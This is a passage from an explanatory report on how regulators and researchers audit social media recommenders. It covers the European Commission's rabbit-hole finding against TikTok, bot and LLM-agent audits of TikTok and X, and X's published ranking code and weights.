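| 19 February 2024 | Commission opens formal proceedings |
| October 2025 | Preliminary finding on researchers' access to public data |
| December 2025 | TikTok's binding commitments end the part on advertising transparency |
| 6 February 2026 | Preliminary finding on addictive design |
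| July 2026 | Preliminary finding on the protection of minors |
| 6 November 2026 | Preliminary finding on the "rabbit hole" effect |

The February finding concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

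The July finding was mainly about privacy, but it also affected the recommender. The European Commission wanted minors' videos to be visible by default only to people the minor had accepted, and wanted TikTok to stop recommending those videos in the For You feed. TikTok could stop recommending them by removing them from the pool of candidates, without changing how the system scores other videos.

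By late November 2026 the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it, according to a Politico count cited in Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026).

### Watching counts as wanting

The November accusation begins with the feedback loop. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the algorithm treats this as interest and recommends more of them. The European Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that such repetition can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. The possible effects it lists include sadness, anxiety, body dissatisfaction and worsening eating disorders.

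The investigators deliberately left out videos that broke the law or TikTok's own rules. One official called the remaining videos the "least harmful" category. A video of what someone eats in a day may do no harm on its own, but the officials were concerned about hundreds or thousands of similar ones. Removing individual videos would not solve this problem.

The Commission found that TikTok's measures for diversifying recommendations don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. The main measure, which TikTok calls "dispersion", is meant to stop its models from recommending a series of similar videos on subjects that may become a problem when someone sees them repeatedly. This kind of safeguard can still leave a lot of repetition. For example, a rule that only prevented two weight-loss videos from appearing in a row would allow 250 of them in a session of 500 videos.

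The second criticism is that users' controls are too weak. The Commission found that the "not interested" button may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. Officials told reporters that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Mozilla found YouTube's "Not interested" button similarly weak.

Suppose a recommender keeps a score for each subject. It adds 1 when a user watches a video to the end and subtracts 10 when she taps "not interested". A teenager has watched 60 weight-loss videos and 20 football videos, so tapping the button once lowers weight loss from 60 to 50. The feed keeps showing her weight-loss videos because 50 is still more than 20. If she watches ten more, the score returns to 60. TikTok's real system is more complicated, but any system that learns continuously from watching can cancel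 out an occasional tap.

### What dropping watch time would do

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations and to rely more on people's stated preferences. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. A Commission spokesperson said that TikTok would have to change its business model in Europe.

If the recommender didn't use viewing time, the teenager in the example could watch a weight-loss video without causing the feed to recommend another. But TikTok would lose its most plentiful data and have much less information about people who rarely press a button. The recommender might then rely more on likes, which one official grouped with viewing time as indirect signals that should count for less than the "not interested" button.

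Stated preferences can also lead to harmful recommendations. A person with an eating disorder may ask for weight-loss videos, just as someone who believes the Earth is flat may give a flat-earth video five stars. The redesign would help people who keep watching something they would rather avoid. For people who want the harmful videos, TikTok would still need to limit repetition, whatever signals it used.

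The Commission has also proposed a law for other platforms. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. If lawmakers don't define "solely" strictly, a platform might comply by adding a small weight for stated preferences while still ranking content mainly by viewing time.

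### What the Commission has made public

Officials say they spent two and a half years developing their investigative methods. They obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. This is plausible, because investigators can observe repetition in a feed without reading any code.

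The public materials describe the conclusions but omit the measurements behind them, including the share of recommendations that repeated a harmful subject and how much that share fell when someone pressed a button. They also don't explain how the investigators chose the 20,000 videos. If each test account watched 500 videos, 20,000 would come from only 40 accounts. Results from a test account that watches every sad video to the end would also exaggerate what most people see, as the bots on YouTube showed.

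The officials said they had to keep their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a test account, but the Commission could still publish the results. TikTok can inspect the investigation file, so it may know much more about the evidence than outside researchers.

Another official said the Commission focused on mental health because its evidence was strongest there. We can therefore infer little from the finding about whether the feed also creates rabbit holes in politics or other subjects.

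At least one public statement was careless. According to the transcript in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that TikTok had 170 million users in the EU and that most of them were children. This can't be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18. The error doesn't affect the reasoning about the recommender, but it gives TikTok something easy to criticise.

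Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) checks part of the accusation against TikTok's public 2025 risk assessment. In the assessment, TikTok acknowledged that its recommendations could narrow what people see, and that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" could harm well-being even when each video followed the rules. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

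TikTok supported the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also didn't state how much repetition it tolerates, and it measured its user controls by how many people adopted them. These gaps support the accusation that TikTok assessed the risk poorly, regardless of what the Commission's secret tests found.

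### Tests inside TikTok

TikTok has been able to measure the effect of its safeguards for years. A New York State lawsuit, unsealed in October 2026, alleges that the company withheld them from some users in experiments. In early 2022, according to the complaint, TikTok withheld a protection against repeated distressing videos from about 10% of its American users, or an estimated 15 million people. One was a 16-year-old who later died by suicide. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* reports that an internal review linked the missing protection to his repeated exposure to harmful videos.

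This was a holdout group like Twitter's, except that its members went without a safeguard. A company testing a protection against serious harm could use a smaller group, exclude minors and end the test as soon as the difference becomes clear.

The complaint also concerns Algo Refresh, a tool TikTok introduced in March 2023 for resetting recommendations. In three experiments that year, TikTok allegedly gave some users a version that appeared to work but changed nothing. It assigned this version more than 63,000 times, though some people may have been counted more than once. TikTok then compared time on the app and advertising revenue between these users and those who had the working tool. An employee had warned that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with the feature's purpose of giving users control.

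According to the complaint, even the working version reset recommendations for only 200 videos, after which TikTok used the person's earlier history again. At 15 seconds a video, that is 50 minutes. This fits the Commission's view that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Clearing an account's entire history worked better in Hosseinmardi's experiment on YouTube.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. A spokesperson said that the company regularly tests features to understand how they work in the real world, and that the lawsuit mischaracterises Algo Refresh (The Straits Times, *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*).

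### The case for TikTok

TikTok responded to the November finding by accusing the Commission of making "a series of statements that are fundamentally inaccurate". In the statement, quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, it also claimed a strong record of protecting users and giving them direct control over what they see, but gave no figures.

TikTok could make a better case than this. The DSA requires reasonable and proportionate safeguards, and a feed can meet that standard without eliminating all repetition. TikTok identified the risk itself, built a system to reduce it and gave people a way to reset their feeds. The New York complaint even offers some evidence that dispersion works, because if withholding a protection in 2022 exposed a teenager to more harmful videos, that protection had some effect when it was on.

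TikTok could also argue that people who are already sad look for videos about sadness, so comparing heavy viewers with everyone else would exaggerate the harm. Some of those videos may also comfort people or encourage them to seek help. The Commission would need evidence about what happens to similar people with less repetitive feeds. TikTok can also fairly object if the public has to judge a test without knowing how it worked.

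These arguments are stronger against the accusation about safeguards than against the one about risk assessment. Even if dispersion works well, TikTok needed to measure whether it reduced repetition, and counting removals of other videos doesn't do that. TikTok could answer much of the criticism by publishing how often people see repeated videos with dispersion on and off.

### Thirty-two months to an accusation

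The Commission reached a preliminary finding on rabbit holes about 32 months after opening proceedings. In November 2023, three months before the proceedings began, the human rights organisation Amnesty International had already published research on depressive and suicidal content in the For You feed.

Other corrections under the DSA have gone further in less time. TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency became binding about 22 months after the Commission opened its case. A case about how people report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram also ended with binding commitments, after 31 months (30 April 2024 to 30 November 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta then had four months to comply.

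The changes Meta promised are easy to check. Reporting a post used to take between 11 and 20 clicks, and Meta agreed to put the reporting tool within two, which anyone can verify by counting. To check whether TikTok has fixed its recommender, the Commission would have to decide which videos count as similar and how much repetition is too much, test the feed for many kinds of user, and repeat the tests because the model keeps learning.

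In Meta's case, 13 months passed between the preliminary finding and the commitments. If the same interval applied to TikTok, its case would end in December 2027, nearly four years after it began. It could end sooner, since the Commission said TikTok had been cooperative and that the Commission wanted a solution more than a penalty. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine could come in 2027.

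Amnesty's Lisa Dittmer argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) that meaningful reform requires binding rules on design. The length of the TikTok case supports her argument. The officials acknowledged that other platforms also push people into rabbit holes, and pursuing a case this long against each one would leave most feeds unchanged for years. But a general rule would have to define a bad recommender in advance, which is hard when companies can change their systems faster than lawmakers can change the rule.

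### Retraining the American algorithm

Courts and owners are also changing TikTok in the United States. In September 2026, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers there. Commission officials said the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

An ownership deal in January 2026 led to a more drastic change. TikTok's American service moved to a new company, which committed to retraining the recommender on American users' data. Retraining replaces less than it seems to, so this change may not show whether replacing a ranking model undoes the effects of the old one.

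Retraining a model replaces the numbers it has learned but doesn't necessarily change its objective. If the new model is still trained to increase viewing time, it can learn again that a sad teenager watches sad videos. The old model's influence may also carry over in the training data, the accounts people follow and the kinds of videos that creators have learned to make.

Comparing American feeds before and after the deal could not isolate the effect of retraining, because users and creators may also have reacted to the new owners. A better test would randomly assign some users to the old model and others to the new one, then compare how often each group saw repeated videos on the same harmful subjects. A third group could use a model trained on the same data but without viewing time as a signal. If only the third group saw less repetition, the remedy would be to change the model's objective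 rather than only retrain it.

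## Automated test accounts: scripted bots on TikTok, AI agents on X

Researchers outside TikTok can create their own accounts, have software operate them, and record what the app shows, but they can't assign TikTok's users to different models. This black-box access lets them see what goes into the system and what comes out, but not its code, weights or training data. Researchers have now automated almost every step of such a test, including deciding what to click.

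### Two accounts that differ in one respect

Suppose researchers want to know whether watching weight-loss videos to the end makes TikTok recommend more of them. They open two accounts with the same declared age and country, and software scrolls through 250 videos on each at the same time. It plays a quarter of every video, except that on one account it plays weight-loss videos to the end. A program then labels all the videos by topic. If weight loss made up 12% of the videos on the account where those videos played to the end and 3% on the other, the difference is nine percentage points.

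Some of this may be chance, because feeds vary even between identical accounts. The researchers therefore also run pairs that behave alike, as a noise baseline. A difference of nine points means little if identical accounts often differ by eight, but if they rarely differ by more than two, lingering is the likely cause. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, gave every account a duplicate with the same name, age and behaviour.

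Accounts also need a clean start and a believable location. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once, so that earlier viewing couldn't affect a later test, and ran its software on computers in the country. Other auditors use proxy servers, which relay an account's traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, cloned TikTok accounts by replaying one account's viewing history on several new ones, which TikTok then treated like the original. Each original had watched every video it was shown on one topic, either cooking, fitness or sports betting. Some clones then marked such videos "Not interested", while others skipped them. Both signals reduced how much of the topic appeared, and the button usually worked better. But when clones went back to watching the videos,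 the topic took over many of their feeds again, more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. This shows how easily a feed relapses, but it doesn't confirm the European Commission's claim that the button stops working after a while, because the clones had resumed watching.

### Repeating TikTok audits three and a half years later

In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok's For You feed to test how well such findings last (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The main one, by Boeker and Urman, was more than three and a half years old. The team ran 17 scenarios. One used identical accounts, and the others used pairs that differed in location, watching time, likes or follows. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

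The work took roughly nine person-months. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and the other team's code was no longer available. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study, and each change required more programming.

| | Earlier audits | Mosnar and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest signal of interest | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
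| Watching more than 75% of a video | Little further effect | Strong further effect when accounts played videos four times |
| Similarity of two identical accounts' feeds | 35% | 10% |
| Share of videos matching the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

If watching has become the strongest signal, a feed can draw someone into a subject without any likes or follows. But Mosnar and colleagues found a reason to doubt that watching outweighs those signals. They used the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap, while likes made in the mobile app appeared as expected. TikTok's recommender may therefore have ignored the bots' likes and follows, which would make watching look more important than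 it is for people who use the app. They also ran most scenarios only once.

The choice of metric mattered just as much. Mosnar and colleagues compared videos by their hashtags. On a strict measure, two videos that share two of ten hashtags are 20% similar. On a lenient one, a single match makes them 100% similar, even a partial match such as "cat" and "cutecat". By the strict measure, feeds within the United States were 25% to 38% similar, and feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar. By the lenient measure, similarity was 80% to 90% within the United States and about 65% between countries. Depending on the measure, an auditor could therefore report that location changes the feed drastically or moderately.

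Another metric, the popularity of the videos shown, did not support the main finding from the hashtags suggesting that watching was the strongest signal. Personalised feeds should contain fewer hits, because niche subjects have smaller audiences. When accounts liked videos or followed creators at random, the popularity of the videos they saw fell by 67% between the first and last 125 videos, compared with 18% for their paired accounts. When accounts watched random videos for longer, it fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for their partners. When accounts acted on set interests instead, it fell by about two-thirds both for them and for their partners. By this measure, only random likes and follows had a clear effect.

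### Why a single audit can't verify a repair

In July 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a bot programmed to linger on sad videos had received "a deluge of depressing content" from TikTok in less than half an hour. According to AlgorithmWatch, Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no rabbit hole. TikTok might have fixed its feed, the supply of sad videos might have changed, or the two teams' bots might have behaved differently. It isn't possible to tell which from the two results alone.

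To verify a repair, a regulator needs to run the same test before and after it, and compare the change with that in a topic the repair did not target. Suppose weight-loss videos fall from 20% of a test account's feed to 12% after TikTok announces a fix. If videos about running, which TikTok had not promised to reduce, fall from 20% to 13% over the same months, most of the drop in weight-loss videos probably has another cause. If running stays at 20%, the fix is a better explanation.

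Testing also has to continue. Faddoul's daily count of conspiracy videos on YouTube reached a low in mid-2019 and then partly recovered, so an auditor who had checked only in June would have declared the repair a success. Mosnar and colleagues recommend continuous audits for this reason, but someone has to keep the software working as the platform changes.

### Fourteen personas on X

A scripted account reacts to hashtags or keywords without reading the post and forming an opinion as a person would. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose the reactions instead. Their agents used X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the American presidential election.

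The researchers wrote 14 personas, eight on the political left and six on the right. Each combined an age, gender, race, education and home town, drawn from population statistics, with a political type defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Committed Conservatives" or "Progressive Left". For every post in the feed, software sent the text and the persona's description to the model GPT-4o, whose output determined whether the account liked the post, followed its author, read the replies or ignored it. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the algorithmic "For you" feed and half on the chronological "Following" feed.

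Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, 80 for each persona, and in their summary they report deploying all of them. But according to an appendix, only 826 passed X's verification. Those accounts recorded over 200,000 views of posts.

For each type of content, the researchers measured how much more common it was in the algorithmic feed:

amplification = (share of "For you" posts ÷ share of "Following" posts) − 1

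| Type of post | Share of "Following" | Amplification, all agents | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −17% |

Posts counted as "toxic" if an automatic classifier rated their language as abusive, and as "polarising" if they set groups of people against each other in a moral conflict. Toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The estimated relative increase of 39% is imprecise, with an interval from 14% to 70%.

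Right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% to about 18.4% of the agents' feeds. This fits Gauthier's study of people, who saw a slightly smaller rise in 2023.

The results of a scripted audit during the same election only partly agree with those of Morosini and colleagues. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts on X for six weeks and found that accounts that followed nobody saw mostly right-leaning content. But left-leaning accounts saw more from their own side and less from the other, whereas Morosini's left-leaning agents saw more right-leaning posts. Ye and colleagues used the feeds of politically balanced accounts as their baseline, while Morosini and colleagues compared each account's two feeds.

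Morosini's baseline may itself reflect X's influence, because before the experiment the agents chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested. Right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones even in the chronological feed, although most of the personas were on the left. A Republican victory that week may explain this, but so may X's suggestions. If the suggestions contributed, the comparison understates X's influence on what the agents saw.

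### Same behaviour, different birthday

The agents also let the researchers test whether X treats people differently according to who they seem to be. They couldn't have learned this by comparing real users, because if a 55-year-old and a 25-year-old see different posts, X may be using their ages or what they click on.

Morosini and colleagues kept the behaviour the same and changed only what X could see:

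Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

π is the rule for how the account behaves, in this case the persona's description. S is the visible attribute, either s₁ or s₀. Y is the outcome, such as the number of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its average over many accounts. In a comparison of real users, π would differ between the two terms.

For example, two groups of accounts might both behave like the same progressive woman, with one group declaring an age of 25 and the other 55. If the share of toxic posts is one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed for the younger accounts, and two points higher for the older ones, the effect of the declared age is one point. For each persona, the researchers changed the age on a quarter of the accounts, the gender on another quarter and the location on another, and left the rest unchanged. X could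 get the age from the declared birth date, and could guess gender from the display name and location from the IP address.

Averaged over all personas, these changes had almost no effect. Only two of the 18 estimates were statistically significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. But when the researchers analysed the personas separately, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect for each of the six types of content.

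Both findings can be true if the name has opposite effects on different accounts. Suppose a male name adds three points of political content for a young progressive and removes three for an older conservative. The average effect is zero, so an auditor who looks only at averages would miss that the name changes what X shows to both accounts.

The evidence for such differences is suggestive. Of 252 estimates, 26 were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. Each estimate compares only about 15 accounts with 15 others. The personas also made different moves, such as from Louisiana to New York or from Massachusetts to California, so X may have been responding to differences between the moves rather than between the personas. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

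### Whether agents behave like people

Morosini and colleagues argue that their agents don't have to imitate people perfectly. If GPT-4o clicks on too much politics, it does so for every copy of a persona, and the error disappears when they subtract one copy's result from another's. This works only if the error adds the same amount to both results. But their results suggest that X's response to an attribute depends on how the account behaves. If so, an effect measured on accounts that don't behave like people may not apply to people.

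The amplification figures are more vulnerable to this problem because the agents' clicks shaped the feed they were measuring. The agents opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked 6%. People react far more rarely. The researchers had told the agents to react to at least one post in five, and the model considered each post without memory of the last, so the posts it had already seen could not make it react less. Left-leaning agents may have opened the replies under hostile posts out of something like curiosity, and X may have counted this as interest. If so, part of the 80% rise in toxic posts would reflect GPT-4o's habits. Running the same personas on another model, or without the option to read replies, would test this.

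Other researchers have compared agents with people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 agents a simulated X feed and added news posts to it. The agents engaged more with news, as people had in an earlier experiment, and the increase was similar relative to the amount of news added. But when Li and colleagues moved two news posts to the top of a 40-post feed, news rose from 1% of the agents' actions to 41%. They had no human result to compare with that figure, and people would probably not react so strongly. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested how well models imitate X users in English and German. They conclude that researchers should measure how realistic such agents are in the same setting they fitted the models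 to.

### Labels, bans and delay

Morosini and colleagues used a language model to label the political and polarising posts among the 200,000, and checked the method on 200 posts. If those 200 were a random sample, only about 13 would have been left-leaning, too few to measure the error rate for that label precisely.

Labelling errors can hide a real effect. Suppose 4% of chronological posts and 5.6% of algorithmic ones are toxic, a true amplification of 40%. A classifier that flags every toxic post but also 3% of harmless ones would label 6.9% and 8.4% as toxic, an amplification of only about 23%. Errors can also create a false effect if they are more common in one feed, for instance because viral posts contain more sarcasm.

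Platforms block bots to stop spam and foreign propaganda, and research accounts get blocked too. TikTok banned five of Mosnar's accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. Some of the proxy servers were not in the country their provider claimed, which may have aroused suspicion. Morosini's team added human-like pauses and gave each account an internet address in its supposed home state. Platforms can't easily tolerate such methods without knowing who runs an account, because they also help spammers and propagandists.

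Test accounts also usually break a platform's terms of service. Mosnar and colleagues interpret Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act as permitting this for research on systemic risks. Morosini and colleagues rely on an American court decision and took advice from a law clinic. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, still consider the law uncertain, despite some rulings in researchers' favour. A university with lawyers may accept the legal risk more readily than a student or a small charity.

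Automation has not made publication fast either. Morosini's agents finished browsing in November 2024, but the paper is dated 1 July 2026, 19 months later. X has since changed its ranking model. The browsing could have been even shorter, because the amplification figures hardly changed after the first week.

### Data from real users

Auditors can avoid simulated behaviour by asking people for their data. Under the GDPR, users can download the data a platform holds about them and give it to researchers, a practice called data donation. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study by Zannettou and colleagues, who used donated data from 347 TikTok users to measure how often people liked videos and how much of each they watched. They found that people left most videos before the end, so a bot that watches every video in full behaves like very few real users.

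The files may be incomplete, as Mosnar and colleagues found with likes and follows. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) checked this on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube by logging everything its test accounts did and comparing the logs with the platforms' files. Donors are also volunteers, so they may not be typical users. Clément Henin, a researcher interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, expects people who donate downloaded files to be more typical than those who use browser plug-ins, which only enthusiasts install. But people with an eating disorder, for example, may not want to share what they watched.

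Donated data show what happened to a person, but not what would have happened if they had been older or had pressed a button. Test accounts can supply that comparison. Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods by having bots replay real people's YouTube histories and then follow the recommendations. To test how TikTok treats children, researchers could similarly replay a teenager's donated history on cloned accounts that declare different ages, so that only the age would vary.

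### What automation has made cheap

Automated browsing now costs very little. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul, 2025) reports 323 experiments in which automated accounts watched about 394,000 videos. AI agents can also handle less repetitive work. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes agents that requested personal data from data brokers and looked for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people away from what they want to do. The agents completed 81% of the tasks at about $0.52 per broker, and security checks caused many of the failures.

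Labelling also costs little, but someone must first decide what to label. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) paired TikTok accounts posing as minors with accounts posing as adults with the same interests, and used models to label 7,095 videos. The DSA bans platforms from using minors' profiles to target advertisements at them, but it counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. TikTok showed the accounts posing as minors few such advertisements and didn't match them to the accounts' interests. It did match influencers' promotions to those interests, especially undisclosed ones. TikTok therefore complied under the law's definition, but would have failed under one that included paid influencers. The study covered only three pairs of accounts over ten days, but more accounts wouldn't settle which definition is right.

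Test accounts also can't show how many people get a feed like the bot's. Suppose an account that watches every sad video ends up with a feed that is 40% sad. TikTok has 169 million monthly users in the EU. If one in 1,000 behaves like that account, 169,000 people have such a feed, and if one in ten does, 17 million people have one. The lower figure may be closer, because people don't click like bots, a difference that also gave rise to the amplification paradox on YouTube. Donated data could narrow the range, but the people most affected may be the least likely to donate. TikTok could use its own logs to count the people who have such feeds.

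## Code and data that the platform itself supplies

Test accounts show how a feed responds to clicks, but only the company can show how the ranking works internally. X has published its ranking code several times since 2023, and European law requires the largest platforms to undergo audits and share data with researchers. In each case, outsiders have to trust evidence supplied by the company they are examining.

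### Three releases of X's code

In March 2023, Twitter published the code for its "For you" feed on GitHub. The repository, *the algorithm*, describes a chain of programs. Some collected candidate posts, a "light ranker" sorted them roughly, and a neural network called the "heavy ranker" scored them.

The release also included the weights given to users' actions. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm?*, a retweet counted as much as two likes, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as much as 75 retweets. Twitter was therefore rewarding posts for starting conversations, much as Facebook had in 2018. Twitter soon changed the file, according to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

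But Twitter withheld the trained model and the data behind it, so outsiders could not calculate what score a real post would get. CSMaP's *Twitter's transparency theater* criticised this omission and Musk's handling of the API, the interface through which researchers had collected tweets.

In January 2026, X published the code of a new system. Its main part is Phoenix, a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. X (2026) explains that it adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI. Phoenix takes a list of what someone has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts how they will react to each candidate post.

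VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that X hid the weights this time, so outsiders learned less about its objective than they had in 2023. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the release would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in the ranking was unclear.

Musk had promised monthly updates with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In mid-May, the repository's introduction listed only one update, dated 15 May, which added a small trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run.

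A much larger release followed on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this release included the weights and the code X uses to train and run Phoenix.

| | March 2023 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | Light ranker and heavy ranker | Phoenix | Phoenix, with the code for training it |
| Weights on users' actions | Published | Withheld | Published |
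| Full trained model | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Artificial data only |

### What the weights show

The August weights include the following.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Tap "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
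| Report the post | −234 |

X added a note the next day to correct some readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The system multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, as in the formula for Ana's feed. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If someone has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.01 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.005.

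On X, a reply now counts as much as five reposts, down from 27 in 2023. Outsiders can see this change, which would be hard to establish with test accounts, but they can't tell from it whether people now see fewer arguments.

For example, with Ana's earlier probabilities and X's weights for likes, replies and reposts, the puppy post scores 0.16 and the council complaint 0.245, so the complaint comes first. If a model trained on different data gave Ana a 2% chance of replying to the complaint instead of 4%, the complaint's score would fall to 0.145 and the puppy post would come first, even though the code and weights were the same.

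### The hand-made rules that remain

X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers design, such as the number of an author's posts that a user liked last month. Phoenix learns from the history of a user's actions instead, so the claim may be accurate for the model's inputs.

It is misleading as a description of the whole feed, because the same document lists twelve filters, a penalty for repeated authors and an adjustment for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The August release gave settings for several such rules. The second post by an author in someone's feed keeps half its score, and later ones keep at least a quarter. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of theirs. X also raises some recent posts by authors with few followers to around 15th or 16th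 place, and removes anything older than 48 hours.

These rules matter for correction because engineers can change them directly. To show people more from accounts they follow, X could lower the 75% to 50% without retraining anything. It could also cut the weight on replies.

Behavior the model has learned is harder to correct than behavior written in code. In 2023, Twitter's code boosted posts by paying subscribers, and engineers could remove the boost by deleting that code. But if Phoenix has learned from users' histories that people reply more to such posts, there is no code to delete. Engineers could demote all posts by subscribers, including ones that users want to see, or lower the weight on replies, which would affect everyone else's posts too. They could also change the training data and retrain the model, but they wouldn't know in advance what else would change.

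A learned ranker makes some other faults easier to find. X reports that dropping hand-made features greatly simplified the systems that prepare its data, which leaves fewer places for logging errors and forgotten rules. Phoenix also scores each post without considering the other candidates, so an engineer can change one detail of a post or a user's history and see how that change affects the score. On balance, X can probably make broad corrections as easily as before, but narrow ones have become harder.

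### Does X run the code it publishes?

X gave outside researchers access before the August release, and they trained and ran Phoenix themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Their test shows that the code works, but not that X uses the same version and settings for everyone's feed. Antipov notes that some settings for new authors depend on the user's experimental group.

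In July, Musk promised that outside reviewers would check whether the live system matched the public code (TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026)). Such a check would be more useful than another release of code if the reviewers could choose what to inspect and when.

X still keeps some parts of its algorithm secret. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules, because spammers could use them to avoid detection. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August code, adds that X blanked out several cutoffs and did not publish Phoenix's trained parameters. These omissions make it impossible to reconstruct why a particular post appeared in a particular feed.

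A new tool called Under the Hood helps answer part of the question. X labels some posts and accounts, for example as suspected spam. A post with such a label may stay visible to its author's followers while X stops recommending it to anyone else. The author still gets likes from regular readers and can't tell why new readers have stopped coming.

The tool lets people download a summary of the labels X applied to their account and posts in the past month. Users must have posted at least ten times that month, and the pilot covers a random selection of accounts at least a year old. The summary could help an author trace a sudden loss of readers to a label. If an author's posts have no label, it can't show whether the ranking model ranks them lower than others. It also depends on X listing its labels accurately.

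### Audits and access to data

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders two other ways to examine large platforms. Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company pays for it and chooses the auditor, subject to rules against conflicts of interest. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

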